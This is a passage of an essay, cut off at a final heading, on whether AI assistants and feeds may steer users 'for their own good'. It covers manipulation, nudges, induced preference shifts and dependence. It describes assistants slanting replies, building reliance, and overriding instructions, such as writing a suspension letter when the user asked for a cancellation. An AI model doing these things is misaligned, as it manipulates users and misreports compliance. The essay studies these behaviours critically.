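The most recent large field experiment on feeds, by Stray and colleagues, found no effect on wellbeing over six months. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, using a browser extension that could not change what people saw on their phones. With the alternatives, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this came from two rankings, one that added news and one that replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes. A ranking can evidently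 serve a worthwhile aim, in this case less political hostility, while making the feed a little less pleasant to use.

### Prediction, improvement and purposes

A provider that claims to know better than its users could mean that its software predicts how satisfied they will say they are, that acting on those predictions makes them more satisfied, or that the software can tell which purposes are worth having. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

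The experiments mostly concern *improvement*, and the results are discouraging for the assistants and feeds that researchers have tested. On *prediction*, they show only that early ratings overstate how much people will like something after a month, a problem that better data could help with. But even accurate predictions might not lead to improvement. People who write less and sleep more may be more satisfied because they have easier jobs, in which case Amira would gain little by copying them.

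A randomised trial would deal with that problem but leave another. Suppose 1,000 people who write at night agree to stop for three months, and that 700 of them gain a point of life satisfaction while 300 lose one. The average gain is 0.4, but a provider that acted on it would make 300 people worse off. Sunstein himself raises this objection to calorie labels, and it also applies to choice engines unless they can identify the 300. A provider could learn something by comparing Amira's mood after early and late nights over several weeks. It can't use that method to learn how finishing her first novel would affect her, because she will only do that once.

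Trials of this kind provide no evidence about which purposes are worth having. Researchers have to choose what to measure before they start, and the results can't show whether they chose the right thing. If night writers were happier after they gave up writing, two readers could accept every number in the study, yet one might conclude that writing had been bad for the writers and the other that some things are worth being less happy for.

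### A perfect forecast

Suppose the software improves until it is never wrong. It predicts that in two years Amira will rate her life at 7.9 out of 10 if she gives up the novel and 7.2 if she finishes it. She believes the forecast, thinks about it for a week and decides to finish the novel.

Sunstein's case for correcting her no longer applies, because she has the information and has made no mistake about how to get what she wants. If the provider insists that she must be biased because she chose the lower number, it assumes that she ought to want the higher one, which the forecast doesn't establish. Someone who equates wellbeing with life satisfaction can say that she has chosen a worse life for herself, but even if that is true, she knew it when she chose.

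The same thing happens without software. A man may know his wife's tastes so well that he can always predict which dish she would enjoy most. This makes him a good person to ask for a recommendation. But if he orders for her without asking, she can object even if she enjoys the meal. Being right about the dish doesn't answer her objection, which is that he didn't let her choose. Similarly, a pollster who could predict every vote correctly would have no right to fill in the ballots.

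If Mill's argument from knowledge were the only argument for liberty, people would have less claim to run their own lives each time a company collected more data about them. Better knowledge does support telling people what the software predicts, and a provider with a perfect forecast would have a strong reason to offer it to Amira. The provider could then help her sleep more if she asked. Telling her would not have failed just because she read the forecast and went on writing, since she may have understood it perfectly well.

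## Influence that works around the user's reasoning

If a provider tells Amira its forecast, she may go on writing anyway. The provider might get better results by withholding the forecast and adjusting what she sees and hears until she decides to go to bed. This would be a poor way to treat her even if it violated none of her rights. It may violate none if every reply is true and the provider has promised her nothing, because on Kant's view she remains free to disbelieve what others tell her.

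In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch imagines that you and your partner are choosing a holiday. You know she gives way more easily after a good dinner, so you wait until then to raise the subject, and she agrees to the place you wanted. You have told no lies and taken nothing of hers. But if you settled nearly everything with her this way, you would not be respecting her as someone who makes her own decisions. Partners, friends and advisers owe each other much that is not a matter of rights, including this kind of respect.

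Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports Sophie Gibert's view that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. If she is correct, we must either find a right that the assistant's shaped replies infringe or stop objecting to them. Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators use another person's capacity to respond to reasons as a means to their own ends. He includes people who manipulate you into reaching a goal of your own, because they still don't leave you free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

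Renzo's view fits Amira's case well. The provider's plan depends on her good sense. It selected the assistant's remarks so that she would weigh them and reasonably reach the conclusion it intended. Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that courtship, which people value, involves a good deal of manipulation. This is a fair warning against condemning every influence that isn't an argument. But two people who are flirting usually both know what is going on, whereas Amira thinks she is getting an opinion on her chapter.

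### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals and succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Philosophers have found manipulation harder to define. Their accounts disagree about whether two things the provider might do for Amira's good are manipulative: ranking posts about writing lower after 11 pm, and having the assistant say nothing false but choose its tone, emphasis and omissions to make her write less.

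On one view, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Neither act goes that far, since Amira thinks about what she reads. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Both acts fit this definition. But Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, points out that people also manipulate each other openly. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice's father doesn't want her to visit New York, and he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Counting every influence that isn't an argument, whether secret or not, would include too much, such as dressing well for a job interview.

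Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, which leads someone into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or misplaced attention. This account fits the assistant well. Suppose Amira asks at midnight how chapter nine reads, and a fair answer would be that the opening drags and the ending is the best thing in the book. The assistant spends four paragraphs on the opening, in a regretful tone, and leaves out the ending. Every sentence is true, but she ends up more discouraged than the chapter warrants. The ranking is harder to classify as trickery, because a post she never sees gives her no false belief.

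A sincere provider would not count as manipulative on some versions of this account. Claudia Mills says that manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad. If the provider's staff believe that Amira ought to feel discouraged, because she would be happier without the novel, they are not manipulators by this definition. Others ask whether the reasons are actually bad, whatever the influencer believes, which seems a better standard for well-meaning providers.

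Pressure can also be manipulative. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse but takes the drug because refusing feels awkward. Unlike a ranking, an assistant could put this kind of pressure on Amira by sounding hurt whenever she opened the manuscript after eleven. This would work better the more she liked the assistant.

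Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators do not choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. They may hide nothing and wish nobody harm. Klenk used to call this carelessness but now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the old word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. Software that optimises a welfare estimate fits this description closely. It keeps a regretful tone if that raises the estimate, whether or not it helps Amira see anything true about her chapter or her sleep. The ranking fits the description too, since moving a post to fortieth place shows her no reason to go to bed. However, the account may be too broad. Someone who puts on cheerful music for a miserable friend isn't trying to reveal reasons either, and few people would call that manipulation.

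Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we need not agree on a definition. We can identify what people complain about in an influence and ask whether it is objectionable. The ranking is hidden and gives Amira no reasons. The shaping of the replies is hidden too, but it also distorts her view of her own work and may exploit her fondness for the assistant. This helps explain why people would mind the replies more, even where neither act clearly infringes a right.

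### Nudges

The late-night ranking is a *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without removing options or greatly changing the money or effort they require. In the standard examples, an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they tick a box to opt out, and a cafeteria puts salads at eye level and chips lower down. Amira can still find the posts about writing if she searches for them. Nobody has threatened her, lied to her or taken away an option, so it is hard to say how the nudge affects her autonomy.

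Enoch's answer starts from two values. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over what one does, and *non-alienation* is living in line with one's deep commitments. An action can promote one without respecting the other. If Enoch's son takes away a dessert that Enoch has resolved not to eat, he helps his father live by his commitments but makes the decision for him.

Enoch then imagines that he keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon, and that the owner of his usual cafeteria helps him by keeping the bacon away from eye level. He keeps his sovereignty because he can still take the bacon, and he lives by his commitments when he leaves it. But the nudge breaks the connection between the two. Without it, he would have kept kosher because he made the decision himself and made it well, whereas now any explanation of why he passed up the bacon has to mention where the owner put it. Enoch compares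 this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by luck rather than through skill.

The provider could help Amira in the same way. It might put the revision clinic first in her feed at 9 pm, because she usually opens whatever comes first. She might then write for two hours, as she wants to. On Enoch's account she still loses a little autonomy, since the order of the feed explains part of what she did. She would lose more from a nudge towards bed, because it would also draw her away from something she is deeply committed to. The bacon example is therefore a better model for helping people with purposes they already have than for steering them towards others.

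Enoch thinks autonomy and its loss come in degrees. The more strongly a default affects what people choose, the less their own decisions explain the result. Announcing a nudge reduces the loss of autonomy without removing it. He concludes that nudging is wrong when the relationship includes a duty not to influence the other person in that way, but not in every case. For example, it is acceptable to smile when you bring up the holiday with your partner, but not to bypass their judgement altogether. A provider plausibly owes Amira more restraint in an assistant she consults about her book than in a feed she opens to pass the time.

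Enoch accepts that a good explanation depends on what the person asking already takes for granted, but this creates a difficulty for his view. Suppose everybody came to assume that providers tune feeds to change people's bedtimes. A good explanation of Amira's early night might then no longer need to mention the tuning. By Enoch's standard her autonomy would be intact, although the provider would be influencing her exactly as before.

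### Reasoning well while nudged

In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, Parmer (2023) argues that people can reason well while a nudge is influencing them. This is a reply to the common complaint that nudges exploit bad reasoning. Parmer thinks nudges work through heuristics, rules of thumb that use only some of the available information. One such rule is to take the first option that is good enough. Amira follows it when she opens the third post in her feed without comparing it with the next two hundred, which is sensible because comparing them all would take too long.

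Parmer sets three requirements for a responsible nudge:

- It should prompt people to use a rule that is a good one for that situation.
- Using the rule should involve the person's own view of what matters. Judging whether a post is good enough does this. Voting for whichever candidate comes first on the ballot does not.
- The person should be able to set the rule aside when she sees a reason to, for instance because she suspects that whoever arranged the options did not have her interests in mind.

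Parmer knew of no study that directly tested whether people set the rule aside in such cases. Amira also cannot suspect an arrangement she knows nothing about, so secrecy removes one of her defences, though she may have others. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people can resist a nudge that isn't transparent. For example, Amira might scroll past the sleep guide simply because she wants to read about dialogue.

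However, Parmer's defence of nudges raises another worry. A grocer puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers sensibly take the first snack that is good enough. They go home with worse snacks and the grocer makes more money, because he relied on them to reason as they normally do. Parmer considers this manipulative. A provider that wants Amira to sleep has a kinder aim, but it could use her good judgement in the same way, for an end she hasn't adopted.

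Enoch could accept all of Parmer's argument. He says his diagnosis can hold even if the person being nudged is reasoning extremely well, since the nudge still explains part of what she does. Parmer's argument is a good reply to people who think nudges work only by making us reason badly, but it doesn't answer Enoch's objection.

Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with Richard Thaler, thinks that most nudges are not manipulative. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts an action as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, Sunstein (2025) says that a convincing ethical objection is less likely when a nudge has legitimate ends, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny. He still allows objections to well-meant but manipulative nudges, certainly if people have not consented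 to them. By this standard, good intentions would not justify a secret late-night ranking. A provider that announced the ranking and let outsiders examine it would have a much better defence.

*Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that a nudge may be unacceptable even if it satisfies John Rawls's publicity principle. As used in this debate, the principle requires roughly that policymakers use only methods they would be willing to defend in public. The argument seems correct, because a provider could defend its ranking well at a conference and Amira might still never notice the ranking's effect on her.

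### Some order is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging reply that somebody has to put the posts in some order. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, calls it pointless to object to nudging as such, because even nature and the weather nudge us. Any order of Amira's feed will have some effect on her bedtime. Listing the newest posts first, for example, favours accounts that post late at night.

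The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones, on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. Similarly, the provider can't avoid influencing Amira, but it can avoid choosing an order *because* of how that order will influence her. Sunstein would partly agree, since he thinks it reasonable to object to particular nudges.

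We can tell an unavoidable effect from a selected one by asking whether the provider would have ordered the posts the same way if the order made no difference to when Amira went to bed. It would still have listed the newest posts first if it did so to keep people up to date, but it would not have ranked posts about writing lower after 11 pm. An assistant likewise has to use some tone. Any effect on Amira's bedtime is incidental if the assistant writes gently because most people find that easier to read, but selected if it does so because that gets her to put the manuscript away.

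Software can select an effect that nobody intended. It can try several tones and keep whichever one improves the welfare estimate, and the staff may never learn that the tone worked by discouraging people. A selected effect isn't always objectionable. For example, a choice engine orders cars so that a buyer can find one that suits her, which is what she asked for. The provider has more to justify when it chooses an order for its effect on a decision that the user hasn't asked for help with.

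### Targeting and testing

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) examines the use of AI to analyse people's data and deliver targeted interventions intended to shape their behaviour. The cafeteria puts its salads at eye level for everybody, but these systems can in principle aim at "an audience of one". They can pick out the people whom a message might persuade, leaving aside those who would act anyway, those who never would and those whom it would put off. They can also fit the message to the person, using a *persuasion profile* that records which tactics work on them. Amira's might show that she ignores warnings about her health but stops writing when the assistant mentions letting her editor down.

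Benn and Lazar found little public information about how widely companies use such profiles. But they say it is common to test different messages on groups of people and keep the most persuasive one, which has a similar effect without a profile.

A provider needs data about many people to choose an effective message for one of them. Suppose that half of all night-time writers stop before midnight, and that a new wording raises this to 52%. The provider would need to test each wording on roughly 10,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large provider could find them in one evening, but testing only Amira, once a night, would take about 55 years. In practice, the provider would learn what works on people who resemble her, use that on her, and then test the winning wording against a new one.

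As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, software that tries out variations and keeps the effective ones could end up influencing users in ways that nobody designed but that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether software without intentions can manipulate anyone. One proposal is to blame the designers if they did not take enough care to prevent such influences. This seems fair when a provider sets its software to raise a welfare estimate and never checks how the software does it.

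Tailoring also makes influence harder for users to notice. Everyone in the cafeteria sees the same counter, so diners can point out to each other where the salads are, but Amira sees only her own messages. Benn and Lazar think persuasion can be morally problematic when it conceals a fact that would make it less effective if people knew it, and that tailoring plausibly does this. People might well resist a company's message if they learned that it was telling others something quite different about the same thing.

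Benn and Lazar hold that manipulation is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a worse choice. In 2021 they judged that online advertising usually had little effect on any one person. They worried more about what they call *stochastic manipulation*, in which a small change in how likely each person is to do something adds up to a large change in what a group does. If a single company showed the new wording to a million people who write at night, about 20,000 more of them would stop before midnight, though none of them could show that the wording was the reason.

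Their view that individual effects are small may not apply to assistants. People glance at adverts, but they ask assistants for advice and, as Luettgau and colleagues found, usually report following it.

### Influence that sounds like care

An assistant can steer people without saying anything false or obviously pressuring them. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) call this *stealth influence*. The assistant might give its recommendation warmly, present one option as the caring one, or gently repeat a suggestion until it feels like the user's own. People don't guard against such influence, because it doesn't feel like coercion.

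Suppose Amira asks whether to finish her chapter tonight, and the assistant replies that she deserves to be kind to herself and stop. This makes writing sound like self-neglect. She asked about a chapter, but to disagree she now has to argue against being kind to herself. If the assistant did this for months, it might also change what she wants.

The pattern is hard to detect because each reply looks harmless on its own. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. Researchers have started to build tests, including *CogManip* (2026). One of its categories uses conversations about life choices to check how objective an assistant's advice is and how far the assistant intervenes.

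Xu and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone can solve the problem, because a user who has gradually handed her judgement over to an assistant may be satisfied with that. They recommend looking at how she reached her decision: whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed. They therefore argue that an assistant should keep alternatives visible, never present a recommendation as the caring option, and never treat agreement as authorisation. The last requirement is too strict as a general rule, since it would cancel a wellbeing mode that a user had knowingly chosen. It makes more sense when the assistant's warmth has produced the agreement.

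### Telling the user

A provider could test any influence by asking whether it would still work if the user knew what the provider was doing and why. Benn and Lazar's point about concealed facts suggests this test, as does Wright's remark that a deceiver's plan depends on the other person's ignorance.

The explanation has to be specific, because almost any influence would still work after a notice that the provider personalises the service "to support your wellbeing". The late-night ranking could still work after a specific explanation, though on Enoch's account it would reduce Amira's autonomy a little. If the provider tells her that the assistant left out its praise for chapter nine so that she would stop for the night, she will ask to hear the praise. She will probably go on listening to the assistant's gentle criticism after learning that it is gentle because people take criticism in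 better that way.

Good reasons usually remain persuasive after this kind of disclosure. Suppose the assistant shows Amira evidence that she edits badly after a short night, and admits that it is trying to persuade her to sleep. The admission doesn't weaken the evidence. The one-sided review of chapter nine, however, influenced her only because she thought it was a fair summary, so it stops influencing her once she knows it wasn't.

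But an influence can pass the test and still be manipulative. Klenk discusses Moti Gorin's example of Adams and Wilson, who are competing for the same promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding his aim. After a particularly stressful event she starts drinking again, even though she knows what he is doing and why. Her work suffers and she loses the promotion. Benn and Lazar similarly note that many cognitive weaknesses affect people's decisions even when they know about them.

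A provider could do something similar by truthfully telling Amira that it sends discouraging messages at 1 am because she is most likely to give in then. If an influence fails the test, it probably depends on her not knowing about it, but an influence can pass and still depend on her being exhausted.

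## Software that changes what people want

A discouraging message at 1 am might change what Amira does that night. Months of such messages might also change what she wants, and a provider that aims to satisfy her could then do so without giving her anything she wants now. A *preference shift* is a change that software causes in what its user wants.

Suppose Amira values finishing the novel at 10 and being well rested at 4, and she can't have both. After months of steering she would value them at 2 and 12. The provider can help her finish or steer her towards rest:

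| | By her present values | By the values she would end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Help her finish the novel | 10 | 10 |
| Steer her towards rest | 4 | 12 |

Software that maximises Amira's final satisfaction will steer her, because her satisfaction would be 12 if steered and 10 if not. Steering scores only 4 by her present purposes. The welfare estimate may be accurate, since the steered Amira would be satisfied and would say so in a survey. The comparison assumes that the steered and unsteered Amira's scores measure the same thing, but a provider assumes this whenever it compares people's satisfaction scores over time.

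Software can steer users' preferences without anyone planning it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them. Software that learns by trial and error to maximise long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to shift users towards those preferences. Amira's purpose is hard to satisfy. If she has an even chance of finishing the book, and gets nothing if she fails, helping her is worth 5 on average. Steering her towards rest would be worth more, even if she ended up valuing rest at only 6.

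### Whose wants should count

Developers often model such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step the software observes a state s and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). Developers train the software to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises expected total reward. The reward function R stays the same throughout, as if people's wants never changed.

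Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They add a variable θ for everything that affects how a person evaluates what happens to her, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The software's actions can change θ as well as the state:

(s′, θ′) ~ T(· | s, θ, a)

Here T gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same evening can have a high reward under one θ and a low reward under another. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Amira's case is ambiguous, so someone has to decide which θ's reward function to use at each step.

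*The present self.* The software could score every step by θ₀, the wants Amira starts with. This gives the right answer in the table, but it would also hold her to the novel if she later had good reason to give it up. The software could also still change her wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. Software that serves his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

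*The later self.* Scoring everything by people's final wants (the final θ) seems sensible if their judgement improves with time, but it ignores how they came to have those wants. This is the objective that steers Amira. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a similar incentive may help explain sycophancy, because people rate an assistant's replies after reading them.

*The self at each moment.* Recommenders that learn from a stream of clicks roughly follow this rule. Suppose the values in the table describe Amira's monthly satisfaction, and steering takes six months, during which she rests but still wants the novel. Over H months, her total satisfaction is 6 × 4 + 12 × (H − 6) with steering and 10H with helping, so steering produces more once H is greater than 24. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases with two possible sets of wants, influence is optimal over a long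 enough period if it eventually leads to sufficiently higher average satisfaction.

Software that optimised only for the next year would not change what Amira wants. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but destroys trust over time. Only software with a longer horizon takes account of that lost trust.

*Agreement between all the selves.* This proposal requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by every θ the person could reach. Steering Amira fails this test by her present values. Helping her write late at night may fail too, because steering would lead her to value rest at 12. Those values can rule out helping her now, even though she will never hold them unless the provider steers her. Doing nothing always passes, and in some of the paper's examples it is the only policy that does.

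Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either allows undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. They doubt that a better formula would solve this problem, because the same mathematics can describe cases that people judge differently. If we replaced Amira's novel with a system for winning at roulette, the table would stay the same, but many people would want the provider to steer her.

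They also acknowledge that their model can't directly express a preference about the change itself. Amira might accept losing interest in the novel after rereading it, but object strongly if she lost interest because the assistant had slanted its replies, even if she ended up wanting exactly the same things. Her complaint would be about what the provider did to her, which a score for the final result doesn't measure.

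### Penalising the shift

Even without a complete theory, developers can discourage some shifts in preferences. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then judge its recommendations by three sets of preferences: those users started with, those they would develop under the new recommender, and those they would have developed by seeing randomly chosen items. Recommendations score well only if they satisfy all three sets.

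They tested this on simulated users. The penalty reduced total engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 on the simulation's scale, but raised the recommendations' score, judged by users' initial preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21. The researchers built the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting preferences, so the result shows that the method can work when the problem exists, but not how common the problem is.

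The main difficulty is that the baseline, a feed of random items, is a crude substitute for life without a recommender. If Amira would drift away from writing because a random feed rarely mentioned it, the penalty would count that drift as natural. The penalty would also discourage good changes that are not on the list of safe ones.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, let the baseline depend on the setting. For educational software, it could be how a human tutor would have changed the pupil. They then limit how far the user's wants may move from that baseline, both at any one time and in total:

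Δₜ < δ_max at every step, and Σ Δₜ ≤ B

Δₜ is the distance between the user's expected wants with the software and under the baseline at time t. The provider still has to choose the two limits, and neither depends on what causes the change. A sound argument and a slanted review use the same amount of the budget if they change Amira's wants equally. Kanwal and Tran also warn that comparing with no intervention would be wrong where someone's existing wants reflect harm, as in addiction.

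### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead let the user's wants change but try to ensure that changing them doesn't raise the software's score. An action can raise Amira's satisfaction by getting her more of what she wants or by changing what she wants. A *path-specific objective* counts only the first of these causal paths. The software scores each action by the wants she would have had under some default action, such as an unslanted reply. Steering her towards rest then scores 4 instead of 12, and helping her finish the novel scores 10.

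They illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and an ordinary agent learns to shove the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by shoving and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Likewise, if Amira changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the assistant, it could respond to her new wants.

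Amira can therefore object to the shaped replies because the provider's software used her wants as a tool for raising its score. Unlike Kant's objection, this one doesn't depend on what belongs to her.

The method lowers the reward, from 10 to 1 in the ice-cream example. It also needs a default action and a causal model of how the user would have changed. Experiments alone generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers need simulations or further assumptions. Either would be hard to justify for a year of conversations with one novelist.

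People's preferences can still change after the software's incentive to change them is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who become more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in their preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, as it did even with random recommendations. Safety therefore depends on what they call *stability*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. The method also doesn't resolve Derek's case. His unsteered wants favour becoming a poet, so software that scores its actions by those wants may still push him into a life he will hate.

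### Shifts in experiments

The formal models show that software can have an incentive to change people. There is also now some evidence that short conversations do change them.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger who was also taking part, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had first chosen a human.

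A further study with OpenAI involved 981 people over 28 days. Daily conversations shifted their preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This result makes it less likely that the shift is just a passing reaction to a recent chat.

Part of the change looks like ordinary learning, because people found the AI more supportive than they had expected. But they learned nothing from the five-minute chats about how it compared with a close friend. A provider that rated its assistant by people's willingness to return would count the change as a success whether or not it came from learning.

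People's values may also change, at least briefly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 200 adults read dilemmas and wrote advice. Some talked to a chatbot before writing, while others read a fixed AI-generated response. The paper reports a temporary shift towards what it calls personal focus. This is much less worrying than what happens to Amira in the table, though people who talk to an assistant every day may have little time to return to normal.

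*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which users prevent long-run drift in their opinions by clicking less and less, but also end up consuming less content. This is a reasonable defence for someone who has noticed the drift and minds it.

### When the user stops checking

An adviser can gain power over someone without changing what she wants. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the way alone, though her destination hasn't changed.

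In Oberman's model, εₜ is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice at time t. With the remaining probability, 1 − εₜ, she does what she would have done anyway. Each message m can increase her reliance:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(m)(1 − εₜ)

The term η(m) is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser receives approval in each round, and the model assumes that people who rely on the adviser more also approve of it more. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The second answer lowers approval in the current round but raises it in every later round.

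Suppose a dependence-building message lowers that round's approval by 0.1 and raises reliance by 0.01, each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval in each later round, and reliance doesn't fade. If the adviser discounts each later round by a further 5%, it needs fifteen later rounds to recover the approval lost by the first such message. The optimal adviser therefore builds dependence in a sixteen-round conversation but not in a fifteen-round one. If the conversation had no length limit and Amira started with no reliance, the adviser would build dependence for 64 rounds and stop once she followed its advice about 47% of the time.

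The same adviser, with the same approval weights, can therefore be harmless in short sessions but harmful in a long relationship. A check at launch would miss this because it measures the person's reliance before the conversations change it. Oberman finds that an outside cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and that wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes its incentive to build more. Neither measure undoes what the advice has already led the person to do.

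The model measures a person's power by what she could still secure if the adviser gave her the worst advice it could, whether or not it ever does. Even a kind adviser can therefore reduce Amira's power if she stops checking its advice. Oberman connects this measure with Pettit's idea of non-domination.

The model leaves out much of what people do with advice. A person in the model either complies with a message or ignores it, and never uses it to form her own plan, as a driver might if she guessed from an odd turn in her directions that there was traffic ahead. The model also excludes the loss of skill through disuse, and it holds her wants fixed, leaving changes in them to future work. But if Amira stopped checking the assistant's opinion of her chapters, the assistant could presumably change how much she cared about the book more easily.

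### Held to an old purpose

If Amira decides in January that she no longer wants to be a novelist, software designed to protect her earlier wants may work against that decision. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people's goals can change significantly over months, which breaks training methods that assume fixed preferences. Life events can also change several wants at once. In an example from *HorizonBench* (2026), a new career affects someone's preferences about work, commuting and money, so one decision can make a stored profile wrong in many places.

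Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that put their picture of a user ahead of the user's current instruction. Six models each held ten-round conversations with a simulated executive about his decision to remove an employee. The executive then reversed course and asked for a document, such as an offer to bring the employee back. The models supplied it in 197 of 270 runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing so in 4 of its 45 and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models also received the requests without any earlier conversation and complied all 130 times, so the earlier conversation seems to explain the resistance.

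In another scenario, a founder decided against taking a company public and asked models for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in 9 of 90 responses. In 45 they withheld it, and in 36 they wrote an email that announced a pause or delay instead of a decision to stay private.

Yang then tested the effect on 360 people, using scripted replies. Participants had backed an investment in a start-up and then told an assistant to write a letter cancelling it. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Forty-five of them sent it, including 11 who afterwards said they wanted to cancel. On average, this group felt no more questioned or pressured than people whose assistant had obeyed.

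Opinions were less firm than these figures suggest. Even with the obedient assistant, 26 of 60 people later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. The scenario was also imaginary, and the models were working from one long conversation, not from memory kept for months. Still, the experiment shows how an assistant could act against Amira's wishes. If she told it to withdraw her novel, it could instead draft an email asking her publisher for an extension, and she might send it without noticing.

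The assistant can reasonably remember Amira's old purpose, and she might welcome a reminder of why she began the book. When the researcher invited the models' opinions, nearly all of them, including the obedient ones, drew on the earlier conversation. Amira can also authorise an assistant to hold her to something. One programmer in Yang's collection of public reports had told an assistant never to write complete code, because he wanted to learn, and was delighted when it later refused to. Without such a request, the assistant should treat its profile of her as a record of what she used to want. Asking whether she means it also has a drawback, since only 60.7% of people sent a letter when the assistant offered its view before writing it, compared with 88.3% when it simply complied.

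### Being glad afterwards

A defender of steering might concede that Amira objects now but predict that she will thank the provider later. People are often grateful for things they resisted, such as being made to practise the piano. Kanwal and Tran make a version of this idea one of their conditions for acceptable influence. They say the person should endorse what happened when she judges it by her preferences at the end.

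A person's later approval of how software changed her is not enough to justify the change, because the change also affects how she judges it. The more thoroughly the software changes her, the more likely she is to approve. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her does. She ends up eating badly without guilt, and approves of what the assistant did.

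Approval also can't determine which life the provider should have promoted, because Amira will look back and endorse the result whether the provider helps her finish the novel or steers her towards rest.

Real conversations give some support to this worry. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found users who had acted on distorted beliefs that an AI had validated, for example by ending relationships or moving house. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Some who had sent personal messages written by the AI did regret it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The study found no evidence that an AI had durably distorted anyone's value judgements, but its method could detect harm only when users recognised it in the same conversation, so it would have missed any steering that users did not notice.

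Regret is therefore better evidence against an influence than gratitude is for it, because a person who feels regret does so despite anything the influence did to prevent it. Gratitude counts for more if Amira still feels it after learning exactly how the assistant changed her mind, spending time away from the assistant, and talking to people who liked the novel. Even then, she would be forgiving the provider for something it was not authorised to do, as a patient might forgive the dentist for the fluoride.

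### Advice that changes people

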